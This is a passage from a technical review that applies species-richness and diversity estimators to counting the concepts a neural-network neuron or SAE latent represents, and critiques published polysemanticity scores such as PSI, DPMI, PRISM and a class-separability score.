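For this neuron, the estimate is 8 + 16/2 = 16 concepts. The sample covers 92 percent of the response, but at least half the concepts are probably still missing. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, multiply the second term by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which lowers the result to 15.8. If no concept appears twice, they replace f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

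Chao1 is a lower bound by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The expected numbers of concepts seen zero times, once and twice are the sums, over all concepts, of (1 − p)^n, np(1 − p)^(n−1) and ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)^(n−2), where p is a concept's share. The inequality implies that the first sum multiplied by twice the third is at least (n − 1)/n times the square of the second. Dividing by twice the third gives the formula. Equality holds only if all the concepts have the same share, and the more unequal the shares, the further the true number can lie above the bound.

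The true richness can be far higher than the Chao1 estimate. Suppose the neuron has four main concepts, with shares of 60, 20, 8 and 4 percent, and 800 others with 0.01 percent each. On average, 50 draws would contain the main concepts 30, 10, 4 and 2 times and four of the others once each, which matches the sample above. Chao1 is therefore still 16, although the true richness is 804, but the coverage estimate is right to within a tenth of a percentage point.

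The sample cannot rule out 8,000 unseen rare concepts, or 80,000, so it sets no upper limit on the Hill number of order 0. At order 2, the missing 8 percent adds between 0 and 0.0064 to a sum of squares of about 0.40, however many concepts share it. That changes the Hill number by less than 2 percent. Sampling noise affects the order 2 value more. With self-pairs left out, the value is 2.5, and one standard error either way gives a range of about 2.1 to 3.0.

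Chao1 is also sensitive to how finely the researcher divides concepts. If two of the four singletons were cat faces and cat legs, and a second researcher labelled both "cat", there would be seven concepts, including two singletons and two seen twice. Chao1 would fall from 16 to 8. An older estimate, which *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) attributes to Darroch and Ratcliff, divides the number of concepts seen by the coverage. It is steadier, falling only from 8.7 to 7.3, but it is too low whenever the shares are unequal.

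### Equal size or equal coverage

Suppose a second neuron shows six concepts in 20 inputs. The first has more concepts, but the researcher examined two and a half times as many inputs. Rarefaction removes this advantage by asking how many concepts a random 20 of the first neuron's 50 inputs would contain. A concept seen *X* times is absent from a random subset of *m* inputs with probability

(ways to choose *m* from the other *n* − *X*) / (ways to choose *m* from all *n*)

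Subtracting each probability from 1 and adding up gives 5.1 concepts for the first neuron, so the second is richer at equal sample size.

Samples of equal size can differ in completeness. Consider one neuron with four equally common concepts and another with 40. Ten inputs would contain 3.8 of the first neuron's concepts on average and 8.9 of the second's. The second would look only 2.4 times as rich, because the sample includes nearly all of the first neuron's concepts but less than a quarter of the second's. To reach a coverage of 90 percent, the first needs about eight inputs and the second about 91. These samples would contain 3.6 and 36 concepts, so the second neuron would correctly look ten times as rich. *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* gives the same reason for comparing plant communities at equal coverage.

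The rarefaction curve gives coverage at smaller sample sizes, because the average gain from one more input equals the share of coverage still missing. If three of the second neuron's six concepts are singletons, its coverage is 85 percent. The first neuron reaches 85 percent with about 13 inputs, which contain 4.2 concepts on average. The second neuron's lead is therefore larger at equal coverage (6 concepts to 4.2) than at equal sample size (6 to 5.1).

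### Predicting what more inputs would show

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, and afterwards asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce Corbet's table:

| Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species | Times trapped | Species |
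|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Good and Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956. If the new effort is *t* times the old, they predict

new species = f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …

For another two years, *t* is 1, so the predicted number of new species is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. The Chao1 formula estimates that Corbet missed at least 94 species.

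The alternating signs come from expanding an exponential as a power series. If a species turns up λ times on average during the first trip, at random and independently of the others, the chance of missing it on the first trip and catching it on the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding e^(−tλ) turns this into *t* times the chance of seeing the species exactly once on the first trip, minus t² times the chance of seeing it exactly twice, plus t³ times the chance of seeing it exactly three times, and so on. Summing each of these chances over all species gives the expected number of species seen that many times, for which the table gives estimates.

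The formula is very noisy when the sample is small. For the neuron with counts of 30, 10, 4, 2 and four singletons, it predicts 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 new concepts in another 50 inputs. If the two most common concepts had appeared 29 and 11 times instead, it would predict 4, even though such a small change in the common counts is no evidence about rare concepts. Orlitsky and colleagues put the typical error at about *t* times the square root of *n*. For another 50 inputs that is about 7 concepts, which is too large for the formula to be useful for this neuron.

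When *t* is above 1, the powers of *t* dominate the sum. For four more years of trapping (*t* = 2), the formula gives 8,388 new species from Corbet's table. Without the six species trapped 15 times, it gives minus 188,220. Orlitsky and colleagues limit this instability by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over many such points. They prove that this works for *t* up to about the logarithm of *n*, and that no method can work for much larger *t* on every distribution. Ecologists are more cautious in practice, and Chiu and Chao advise extrapolating richness to no more than double or triple the sample size.

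Going further requires an assumption about the unseen concepts. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that the shares of rare species follow a power law, and predicts S((1 + t)^a − 1) new species, with *a* equal to f₁/*S*. For the neuron, *a* is 4/8, so 5,000 more inputs would show about 72 new concepts. Chao1 gives a lower bound of only eight. The sample cannot show which figure is more accurate, and there seems to be no evidence yet on whether a neuron's rare concepts follow a power law.

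### The inputs that researchers look at

These estimators assume that the inputs are independent random draws and that the labels are correct. Interpretability researchers often break the first assumption when they choose inputs. The ten sentences that activate an SAE latent most are still the standard basis for automatic explanations, as in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), where some latents had fewer than ten activating sentences.

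Suppose a neuron responds to one concept at a strength of about 10 and to ninety others at a strength of about 1. The strong concept accounts for 10 percent of its firings, and each of the others accounts for 1 percent. Out of 1,000 inputs that activate the neuron, about 100 contain the strong concept, so the 20 with the strongest activations all do. Those 20 inputs yield one concept and no singletons, so Good–Turing estimates coverage at 100 percent and Chao1 estimates a total of one concept. A random 20 would contain about 17 concepts. Both estimators use only the concept counts, so their results don't reveal that the inputs were picked by strength.

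Looking at more top examples would not help until the researcher had gone through all 100 inputs with the strong concept. Sampling only the strongest activations is also a choice about what to measure. For this neuron, the Hill number of order 2 is 53 when concepts are weighted by firing frequency, 3.6 by total activation and 1.2 by squared activation. Concluding that the neuron represents one concept is therefore nearly right if squared activation is what matters, but badly wrong if the aim is to guess which concept made the neuron fire. In real neurons, concepts usually differ less in strength than they do here.

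In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in any one dataset usually showed a consistent pattern, but across four datasets the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Some of these may be spurious, since two annotators also agreed that there was a pattern in 14 percent of random sets of ten sentences. Random directions in activation space behaved much like neurons, so the result is better evidence about the method of looking at top examples than about how polysemantic BERT's neurons are.

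Some tools sample more widely. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI draws examples from all ten deciles of a latent's activations, and a method called N2G uses up to 16 random non-zero activations. Each decile contains the same number of firings, so equal draws from all ten come close to a random sample. Either approach would meet the estimators' first requirement, but a sample of 16 would miss a concept with a 5 percent share 44 percent of the time.

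### Neighbouring tokens

Recording a neuron on every token of a text quickly produces a large sample, but neighbouring tokens tend to be about the same thing. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how many consecutive tokens SAE latents stay active for in five language models. These runs generally grew longer with depth, though they levelled off or shortened slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the growth disappeared when they shuffled the tokens within each text, which leaves each latent's frequency unchanged, so the growth mainly reflects the order of the text rather than some latents firing more often.

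This kind of repetition makes estimated coverage far too high. Pananjady and colleagues analyse a sequence in which each item repeats the previous one with probability 1 − *p* and is otherwise a fresh draw. Suppose a neuron's concept changes on average once every 20 tokens, and each change picks one of 10,000 equally common concepts. A sample of 1,000 tokens then contains about 50 concepts, so the true coverage is about half a percent. But a concept is a singleton only if it lasts a single token, so there are only two or three singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is above 99 percent.

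The remedy for dependence between neighbouring draws is to count a draw as new if its concept appears nowhere outside a window around it, even if the concept appears several times inside. The accuracy depends on *n* divided by the mixing time, which is the number of steps until a draw is nearly independent of earlier ones, so 1,000 tokens may give only as much information as 50 independent draws.

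A simpler option is to treat each document as one draw and record which concepts it contains, counting each concept once. Eriksson recommends the same approach for butterflies, with each day's catch as one draw, because catches on different days are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies are. The Good–Toulmin formula still works on such data, even when concepts within a document depend on each other, as long as the number of concepts per document is limited. Eriksson points out that without a limit, every undiscovered animal might live in a single cave, and samples taken outside it would give no hint of them.

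### False singletons

Labelling errors do most harm when each produces a label that appears nowhere else. Suppose a neuron is perfectly monosemantic, and a language model labels 5,000 of its inputs but gives 2 percent of them a unique wrong description. The sample then contains one real concept and 100 false singletons. No label appears exactly twice, so Chao1 is 101 + 100 × 99/2, or 5,051. The diversity of order 2 is 1.04. A larger sample makes Chao1 worse because it adds more false singletons.

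Biologists face this with DNA sequencing, where a misread sequence looks like a new species. Chiu and Chao reanalysed 9,988 sequences of viruses from pig faeces, which appeared to contain 8,833 types, 8,025 of them singletons. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of types was 62,057. They then estimated the true number of singletons from the numbers of types seen two, three and four times, which errors rarely affect. This gave 2,831 singletons and reduced the Chao1 estimate to 10,261. The diversity estimate at order 2 also fell, from 27,801 to 6,404, so using a high order only partly protects against sequencing errors when most of the sample consists of singletons.

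The correction does not work on a sample as small as the neuron's 50 inputs, because it divides by the numbers of concepts seen three and four times, and no concept in that sample appears three times. It would also fail if a labeller repeated the same mistake, since the false concept would then appear several times and look genuine. As a more widely applicable check, a researcher can plot a neuron's number of singletons against sample size before trusting Chao1. In Chiu and Chao's simulations, this number eventually fell when the labels were correct, but kept rising when 10 percent of individuals were wrongly assigned to new species.

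### Theorems a language model has not named

The closest published application to language models examines their outputs. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems and human diseases nine models could name. For theorems, they sent each model the same prompt, which asked for 20 theorems, 30,000 times. They kept only names they could find on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. They used a smoothed Good–Toulmin formula, which they call smoothed Good–Turing, to predict how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many further queries.

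| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Fraction named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower because more of ChatGPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely in its answers. Li and colleagues write that models typically express 20 to 50 percent of their knowledge. But in the theorem task, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total.

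The totals depend on a very long extrapolation. Li and colleagues hid part of their data and accurately predicted it from the rest, but they tested *t* only up to 3. They used *t* = 100 for the totals, far above the logarithm of 600,000 answers, which is about 13. At that distance, the guarantee proved by Orlitsky and colleagues is too weak to be useful. Ignoring a constant factor, it limits the error score to 0.83, while always guessing half the possible maximum scores 0.25.

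Li and colleagues chose 100 partly because their estimates level off at around *t* = 80. This plateau is no reason to think that the models have run out of theorems, because the formula would level off whatever they knew. It uses only the first *k* counts, with *k* between 6 and 10, and the multiplier of each count approaches a fixed number as *t* grows. For *k* = 8, the prediction approaches 8f₁ − 28f₂ + 56f₃ and so on.

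The estimates also depend on the prompt, since clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The 20 theorems in one answer are not independent draws, because a model tends not to repeat a theorem within a list. Treating each answer as a single draw, as Eriksson treats a day's catch, would suit the data better.

None of this shows how many concepts any component represents, because Li and colleagues recorded no activations. A model that can name 1,700 theorems might use a separate latent for each or represent them all with the same few hundred neurons. The same procedure could be applied to a neuron, with random activating inputs in place of answers and concept labels in place of theorem names. Theorems are easier to count, however, because separate queries are independent by design and researchers can check online whether two names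 mean the same thing.

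## Polysemanticity scores based on clusters and labels

Estimating how many concepts a sample has missed requires a label for every input in the sample. Published polysemanticity scores get these labels either by clustering the inputs that activate a component or by using classes that people have already assigned. In an early count done entirely by people, readers identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron (Geva and others, 2020, cited in the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*). The scores in this section automate that work, and each depends on assumptions about what a concept is and how much weight each concept gets.

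### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score the channels of an image network. A channel applies the same detector at every position in an image. For each channel, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most, turn each patch into a vector with CLIP, and group the vectors with k-means. This algorithm divides vectors into *k* clusters by assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moving the centres to the middle of their clusters, and repeating. They try every *k* from 2 to 5 and keep the clustering with the highest average silhouette. The silhouette of a patch is

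s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

where *a* is its mean distance to the other patches in its cluster and *b* is its mean distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart.

The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) multiplies three factors. Separability is the average silhouette. Label alignment measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images the patches came from. Nameability is the gap between a cluster centre's best and second-best matches among 1,602 short captions, averaged over clusters. Gupta and Kumar calibrate each factor by recomputing it on 20 randomised versions of the data. They subtract the mean of the randomised values, divide by their standard deviation and map the result to the range from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means chance level. A channel at chance on all three factors has a PSI of 0.125.

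They applied this to two late stages of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, using images from 200 classes. The median channel in the last stage scored higher than three-quarters of the channels in the stage before it, so they conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. But the top channels in the earlier stage respond to things like fur and stripes, which occur in many classes, while those in the last stage respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Object parts are easier to name and match class labels better, so PSI could rise with depth even if every channel responded to the same number of concepts.

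The nameability factor doesn't compare the names of different clusters, so a channel for dogs that k-means has split in two would get a high nameability factor if "dog" were clearly the best name for both halves. The captions consist of 267 names in six phrasings each, and the definition implies that the gap is taken between individual captions. If so, the second-best caption for a cluster of dogs could easily be the same name in a different phrasing, and the gap would be tiny even if the name were obvious.

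Because *k* starts at 2, PSI cannot be used to identify a channel as having only one concept. Gupta and Kumar's example of a fairly monosemantic channel, which fires for dog faces, still has subclusters that differ in pose and viewpoint. Only the other factors in PSI can lower such a channel's score.

Suppose a neuron responds to ten unrelated concepts, with five patches each, and the distance between two patches is 0 if they show the same concept and 1 otherwise. With five clusters, k-means by cosine distance puts two concepts in each cluster. Each patch then has *a* = 5/9 and *b* = 1, for a silhouette of 0.44. A neuron with two, three, four or five such concepts has a silhouette of 1. Raw separability is therefore the same for two to five concepts and falls as more are added. Most high-scoring channels in ResNet-50 had two or three clusters and very few had four or five, so the limit of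 five clusters may seldom matter for the 50 strongest patches. It would matter more for a sample that included weaker activations.

PSI also violates the replication principle, because it is a product of three numbers below 1. Pooling nine channels that share no concepts and each score the chance level of 0.125 would have to give 9 × 0.125 = 1.125, which is impossible. Some measures with an upper limit can still be converted to a Hill number, such as the probability that two random draws differ. PSI can't, because its separability factor doesn't distinguish two concepts from five. It is better understood as a measure of how strongly the evidence suggests that a channel's top patches form several nameable groups.

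The rankings are also unstable. With 10 patches per channel instead of 50, the rank correlation with the original ranking is only about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With 40 patches it is only 0.42, although the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50 strongest. These figures are hard to reconcile with Gupta and Kumar's description of the rankings as robust to reasonable changes in settings. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with another gave nameability values that correlated at 0.21 with the originals. The effective sample may also be smaller than 50, because the definition allows several patches to come from neighbouring positions in one photograph.

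To test whether the clusters matter to the network, Gupta and Kumar replaced the image patch that most activated each of ten high-scoring channels. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it. Pasting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect.

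These results support grouping the images into these clusters, but they are hard to interpret as evidence of polysemanticity. Both clusters come from the 50 patches that activate the channel most strongly, so a channel that responds to two concepts should stay active when a patch from one cluster replaces a patch from the other. The drop in activation may mean that the channel also depends on the patch's surroundings, which a patch from the same cluster fits better. The experiment also measures only the channel's own activation, whereas Barez and colleagues' definition requires an effect on the model's behaviour.

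### A null that leaves the clusters intact

Gupta and Kumar checked PSI by measuring how well it separates real channels from randomised ones. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a real channel chosen at random scores higher than a randomised channel chosen at random. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Score | Last stage | Stage before |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.987 | 0.940 |
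| Separability alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Label alignment alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| Nameability alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |

The separability result cannot mean what it appears to. To randomise the geometry, Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors of a channel by the same random rotation *R*. The dot product of two rotated vectors is

(Rx)·(Ry) = x·(RᵀR)y = x·y

because RᵀR is the identity for any rotation. Every length and every cosine distance therefore stays the same. The silhouette depends only on those distances and on which patches are in which cluster, and k-means with the same starting assignment produces the same clusters. Rotating the vectors is like turning a map on a table, which doesn't move any town closer to another.

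If the procedure were carried out exactly, all 20 null silhouettes would equal the real one. The difference between the real value and the null mean would be zero, so every channel would have a calibrated separability of 0.5, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Gupta and Kumar note that rotations preserve distances, but they attribute the AUROC of 1.000 to the null destroying the geometric structure.

Something else must have produced the 1.000. The code may use a different null from the one in the text, or k-means may have started from different random points in different runs. In the second case, the null silhouettes would vary slightly, and dividing by their very small standard deviation would magnify any difference between them and the real silhouette. If the real silhouette were 0.200 and the null runs averaged 0.199 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the calibrated separability would be 0.88.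 Giving the real data a few more restarts than the null data could put nearly every real channel ahead of its null.

Whichever explanation is right, the figure is not evidence that the patches form clusters, and the AUROC of the full PSI is doubtful for the same reason. The label alignment null is sound, since shuffling the cluster assignments breaks their link with the classes. But a channel can score above this null without representing two unrelated concepts. For example, a channel that responds to dogs would do so if its clusters separated poodles from Labradors. A more useful null for separability would be a single cloud of random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones, which would represent a neuron with one varied concept.

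### Letting the data set the number of clusters

In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar drop the limit of five clusters. Their Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters without fixing their number in advance, then multiplies the number of clusters by their average separation. They measure the separation between two clusters by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in bits ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

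This index is closer to a count than PSI is. If a neuron has *n* clusters that don't overlap, the average separation is 1 and the index is *n*. Cluster sizes don't directly enter the product, so in these cases the index behaves like richness, and a cluster with 1 percent of the inputs counts as much as one with 90 percent. The divergence also ignores the distance between clusters that don't overlap. Tight clusters for poodles and Labradors would count as two full concepts, just like clusters for poodles and cars.

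Replication fails when clusters overlap. For example, a neuron with two clusters whose separation is 0.5 has an index of 1. Pooling it with another such neuron that shares none of its concepts gives four clusters and six pairs. Two pairs have a separation of 0.5 and four have a separation of 1, so the average is 0.83 and the index is 3.33, but replication requires 2.

The model's prior, its assumption about the clusters before it has seen any data, also favours more clusters in larger samples. In a Dirichlet process with concentration α, the first input starts a cluster, and after *i* inputs the next one starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i). The expected number of clusters for *n* inputs is therefore

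1 + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + n − 1)

For α = 1 this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 4.5 for 50 inputs, 6.8 for 500 and 9.1 for 5,000. It keeps growing as inputs are added, whereas the number of concepts found in a neuron levels off if they come from a finite list. Clear clusters in the data can outweigh the prior, but where the evidence is ambiguous, a neuron tested on more inputs will tend to look more polysemantic. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of inputs and the same α for every neuron.

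Gupta and Kumar report that their score had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the known answer on a toy benchmark, better than seven other scores. Removing the prior, which they call essential, lowered the correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045, so most of the performance doesn't depend on it. A harder test used a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on a clock face. Fourier analysis shows which frequencies each neuron responds to, which gives an independent measure of its polysemanticity. The correlation fell to 0.255 on this test, which accounts for less than 7 percent of the variation in ranks. It is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸), but a correlation that weak reaches such a p-value only with several hundred neurons.

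They also find that language models are more polysemantic than vision models by 0.8 standard deviations, across six architectures. This comparison is harder to interpret than one between two neurons in the same layer, because the inputs differ too. A sample of text may fall into more clusters than a sample of images.

In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues also choose the number of clusters separately for each neuron. They object that earlier methods depend on a preset number of clusters and on rules specific to one architecture. They use SPICE to compare polysemanticity in convolutional and transformer image models.

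Choosing the number of clusters automatically still leaves open how finely to divide the inputs. One common approach starts with every input as its own cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters until the next merge would exceed a chosen distance. Suppose a neuron responds to poodles, Labradors and cars, with a distance of 0.2 between the breeds and 1 between either breed and cars. A cutoff of 0.1 gives three clusters, 0.5 gives two and 1.5 gives one. Unlike the silhouette, this method can find a single cluster. But the cutoff in effect rounds each similarity to 0 or 1, while a similarity matrix would let the two breeds count as between one and two concepts.

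### Clusters with written descriptions

PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, always divides a neuron's 1,000 excerpts into five clusters, so it measures polysemanticity by how much the clusters differ. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster and writes a short description of what they share. A text encoder turns the five descriptions into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of vectors. A low score means the descriptions have little in common and the neuron is polysemantic.

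Given a measure of likeness between clusters, the score converts to an effective number of concepts. If the five clusters have equal shares and an average pairwise likeness of *m*, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 2 is 5/(1 + 4*m*). One neuron in GPT-2 XL has a score of *m* = 0.38, which corresponds to 1.98 concepts. If no cosine is negative, the effective number ranges from 1 for identical descriptions to 5 for wholly unrelated ones, so it can't exceed the fixed number of clusters.

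PRISM itself assumes equal shares, since its average ignores cluster sizes. If five unrelated clusters divided the 1,000 excerpts so that one held 900 and the others held 25 each, the conversion would give five concepts, while the Hill number of order 2 would be 1.23. K-means already supplies the cluster sizes, so using them as shares would take no extra work.

Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions by asking a language model to write ten texts for each one, then comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 random texts. Their AUC is the probability that a text written from the description activates the neuron more than a random text does. They varied the number of clusters for neurons in GPT-2 XL:

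| Clusters | AUC of the best description | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The best description's score rises with the number of clusters, partly because there are more descriptions to pick the best from. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions borrowed from other neurons, the average AUC was 0.52, close to chance, but the best of the five reached 0.65. The average score falls as coherent patterns get split, and neither column has a turning point that would show how many concepts the neurons have.

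Seven people also labelled the clusters of eight neurons and latents and rated how coherent the labels were. The ratings generally agreed with PRISM. For the GPT-2 XL neuron with a score of 0.38, the human rating was 0.40. PRISM's polysemanticity scores did not consistently rise or fall across layers, whereas PSI shows a trend with depth in ResNet-50.

SAE latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, had the most similar descriptions of any group, so they count as the most monosemantic. But the average AUC of those descriptions was 0.43, which is worse than chance. The score may be low partly because the formula counts ties as zero, including when a latent is exactly zero on both texts, while the usual AUC counts them as half a point. Still, the similarity of a latent's five descriptions is weak evidence about the latent when it is unclear whether the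 descriptions fit.

Gemini's instructions are to look for overarching concepts and not to list the highlighted words, which makes word detectors hard to recognise. The descriptions of a neuron that detects the written word "bank" would probably never mention the word. A single description can also mislead. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, the latent that fires on 47.5 percent of inputs has the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

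Sampling more widely would not be a simple improvement. When Kopf and colleagues drew excerpts from the lowest quarter of activations, the best description had an AUC of 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 they got from shuffled random sentences. But a description scores well on this test only if it describes text that activates the neuron more than usual. An accurate description of weakly activating text should score poorly, so the result doesn't show that weak activations are meaningless.

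*TopK Language Models* (2025) groups tokens instead of excerpts. It selects the tokens whose average activation is above 70 percent of a near-maximum value for the neuron, and its semantic entropy measures how widely their similarities spread over a fixed set of bins. Each token's activation is averaged over all contexts, so "bank" is one entry regardless of its meaning, which suits neurons that detect particular words. The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of bins, so the number of bins limits the result much as *k* does in PRISM.

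### Whether the activation reveals the class

Scores based on class labels don't need clustering, but they still need a rule for when a neuron that responds to several classes counts as polysemantic. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) first took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class and measured how many were in the top 80 for every class. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the overlap was about 38 percent for the model's own units, 18 percent for an SAE with 16,000 latents, and lower still for an SAE with 65,000. However, the comparison favours large dictionaries, because 80 units are 3.5 percent of the model's 2,304 but only about 0.1 percent of 65,000.

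They also object that overlap treats all shared neurons alike. A neuron might respond to sports news with activations around 10 and to business news with activations around 20, so that anyone who saw the exact value could tell which it was. Their separability score captures this. For *k* classes, let *JSD* be the entropy of the neuron's activations when all classes are mixed equally, minus the average entropy within a class. The score is

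S = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every class and 1 if no two classes overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues average it over all units in a layer. On AG News, which has four classes of news article, the average was 0.37 for the model's own units, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for the larger one. SAEs also scored higher than the model's own units on the other four datasets.

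A high score need not mean that a neuron is monosemantic, as three idealised neurons with four classes show:

| Neuron | *JSD* in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High for one class, low for the other three | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| High for two classes, low for the other two | 1 | 0.71 |
| A different range for each class | 2 | 1 |

The neuron that singles out one class has the lowest score, though it is the most monosemantic by any ordinary standard. The effect is stronger with more classes. By the formula, a perfect detector for one of the 14 classes in DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, would score 0.31, below the model's own units' average of 0.405. The score rises with the effective number of classes that the activation can distinguish, which is 2 to the power *JSD*.

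Fereidouni and colleagues deal with this by giving a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to a single class. This exception can apply to SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs, but hardly ever to the model's own units, which are almost never exactly zero. It can also make scores change abruptly. If a latent's zeros count as activations, a single nonzero activation on a second class could lower its score on AG News from 1 to about 0.64. Some of the advantage of SAEs may therefore come from this rule.

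Rarely active latents can also look separable by chance, because Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the distributions with histograms. Suppose a latent responds identically to two classes, but the data contain only ten activations for each, spread evenly over 100 bins. Most activations will be alone in their bins, so the two histograms will hardly overlap. Without smoothing, the score would average about 0.95, although the true value is 0. As with singletons in a small sample, the remedy is to require a minimum number of activations or to compare each score with one computed after shuffling the class labels.

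Averaging over all units also requires choosing how to weight them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* criticises this kind of equal weighting because a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activation. Across the SAEs it covers, which have thousands or tens of thousands of latents, the ten latents that fire most often account for a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on an input. An equal average can hide poor separability in those ten.

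Separability helps predict how selectively a model can be edited. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the models lose one class while keeping the others, by suppressing activations in the ranges typical of that class. Across models and datasets, the separability score had a correlation of 0.77 with how selectively this worked. Part of the correlation reflects the gap between SAEs and the models' own units, since SAEs did better on both measures. But for the larger SAE alone, the published figures for the five datasets give a correlation of about 0.64. A neuron that responds to four classes in four separate ranges is polysemantic, but it suits this kind of editing well.

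### Counting letters

One score in this group counts the letters of the alphabet that a latent responds to. It uses the first-letter task from *A is for Absorption* (2024), in which a language model has to name the first letter of a token such as "dog". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the task to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, the paper picks the latent whose input weights best match a direction that predicts that letter. It then counts the letters for which this latent fires on at least half the tokens, and averages the counts over the alphabet. A latent's precision is the fraction of its firings that fall on its own letter.

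| SAE | Latents active per token | Letters counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 8.9 | 0.16 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

In the densest SAE, a latent chosen to represent one letter fires on at least half of a letter's tokens for an average of 8.9 letters. The averages for the two sparser TopK SAEs of the same size are 0.3 and 1.0, so Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting an SAE's sparsity alongside any claim about its structure.

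An effective number is at least 1 for any component that responds to something, so a count of 0.3 cannot be one. The count is this low because most of these latents miss more than half of their own letter's tokens. Zhang and colleagues trace many of the misses to absorption, in which a narrower latent, such as one for tokens that begin with "st", fires in place of the latent for "s". On 35 percent of a letter's tokens in this SAE, only such narrower latents fire.

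A count of 1.0 can also be misleading. With 160 active latents per token, the average precision is 0.42, so more than half of a typical latent's firings are on other letters. For a latent with that precision, the Hill number of order 2 would be 1.95 if one other letter had the remaining 58 percent of firings, and 5.3 if all 25 shared them equally. The threshold count misses these firings because it is based on how often the latent fires when a letter is present, not on each letter's share of the latent's firings. A latent could fire on 40 percent of the tokens of every letter and have a count of zero, while one that fired on 60 percent would have a count of 26.

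The letters of the alphabet may not match the concepts a model uses. Zhang and colleagues looked for the most selective latent that covers most of the tokens starting with a given letter. The latent for "b" also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". Each letter's latent fired on 25 to 90 percent of the tokens with that letter in second place, compared with 3 to 27 percent of the tokens where the letter was in neither of the first two places. They conclude that such latents represent something like "the letter near the start". If so, the response to a "b" in second place is part of the same concept, though a list of first letters would assign it to a different one.

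The table sets out the choices behind the main scores in terms of the diversity formulas.

| Score | Concept | Weight of each concept | Likeness | Inputs | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | One of 2 to 5 clusters | By number of patches in two of the three factors | Distance between CLIP vectors | Top 50 patches | 0 to 1 |
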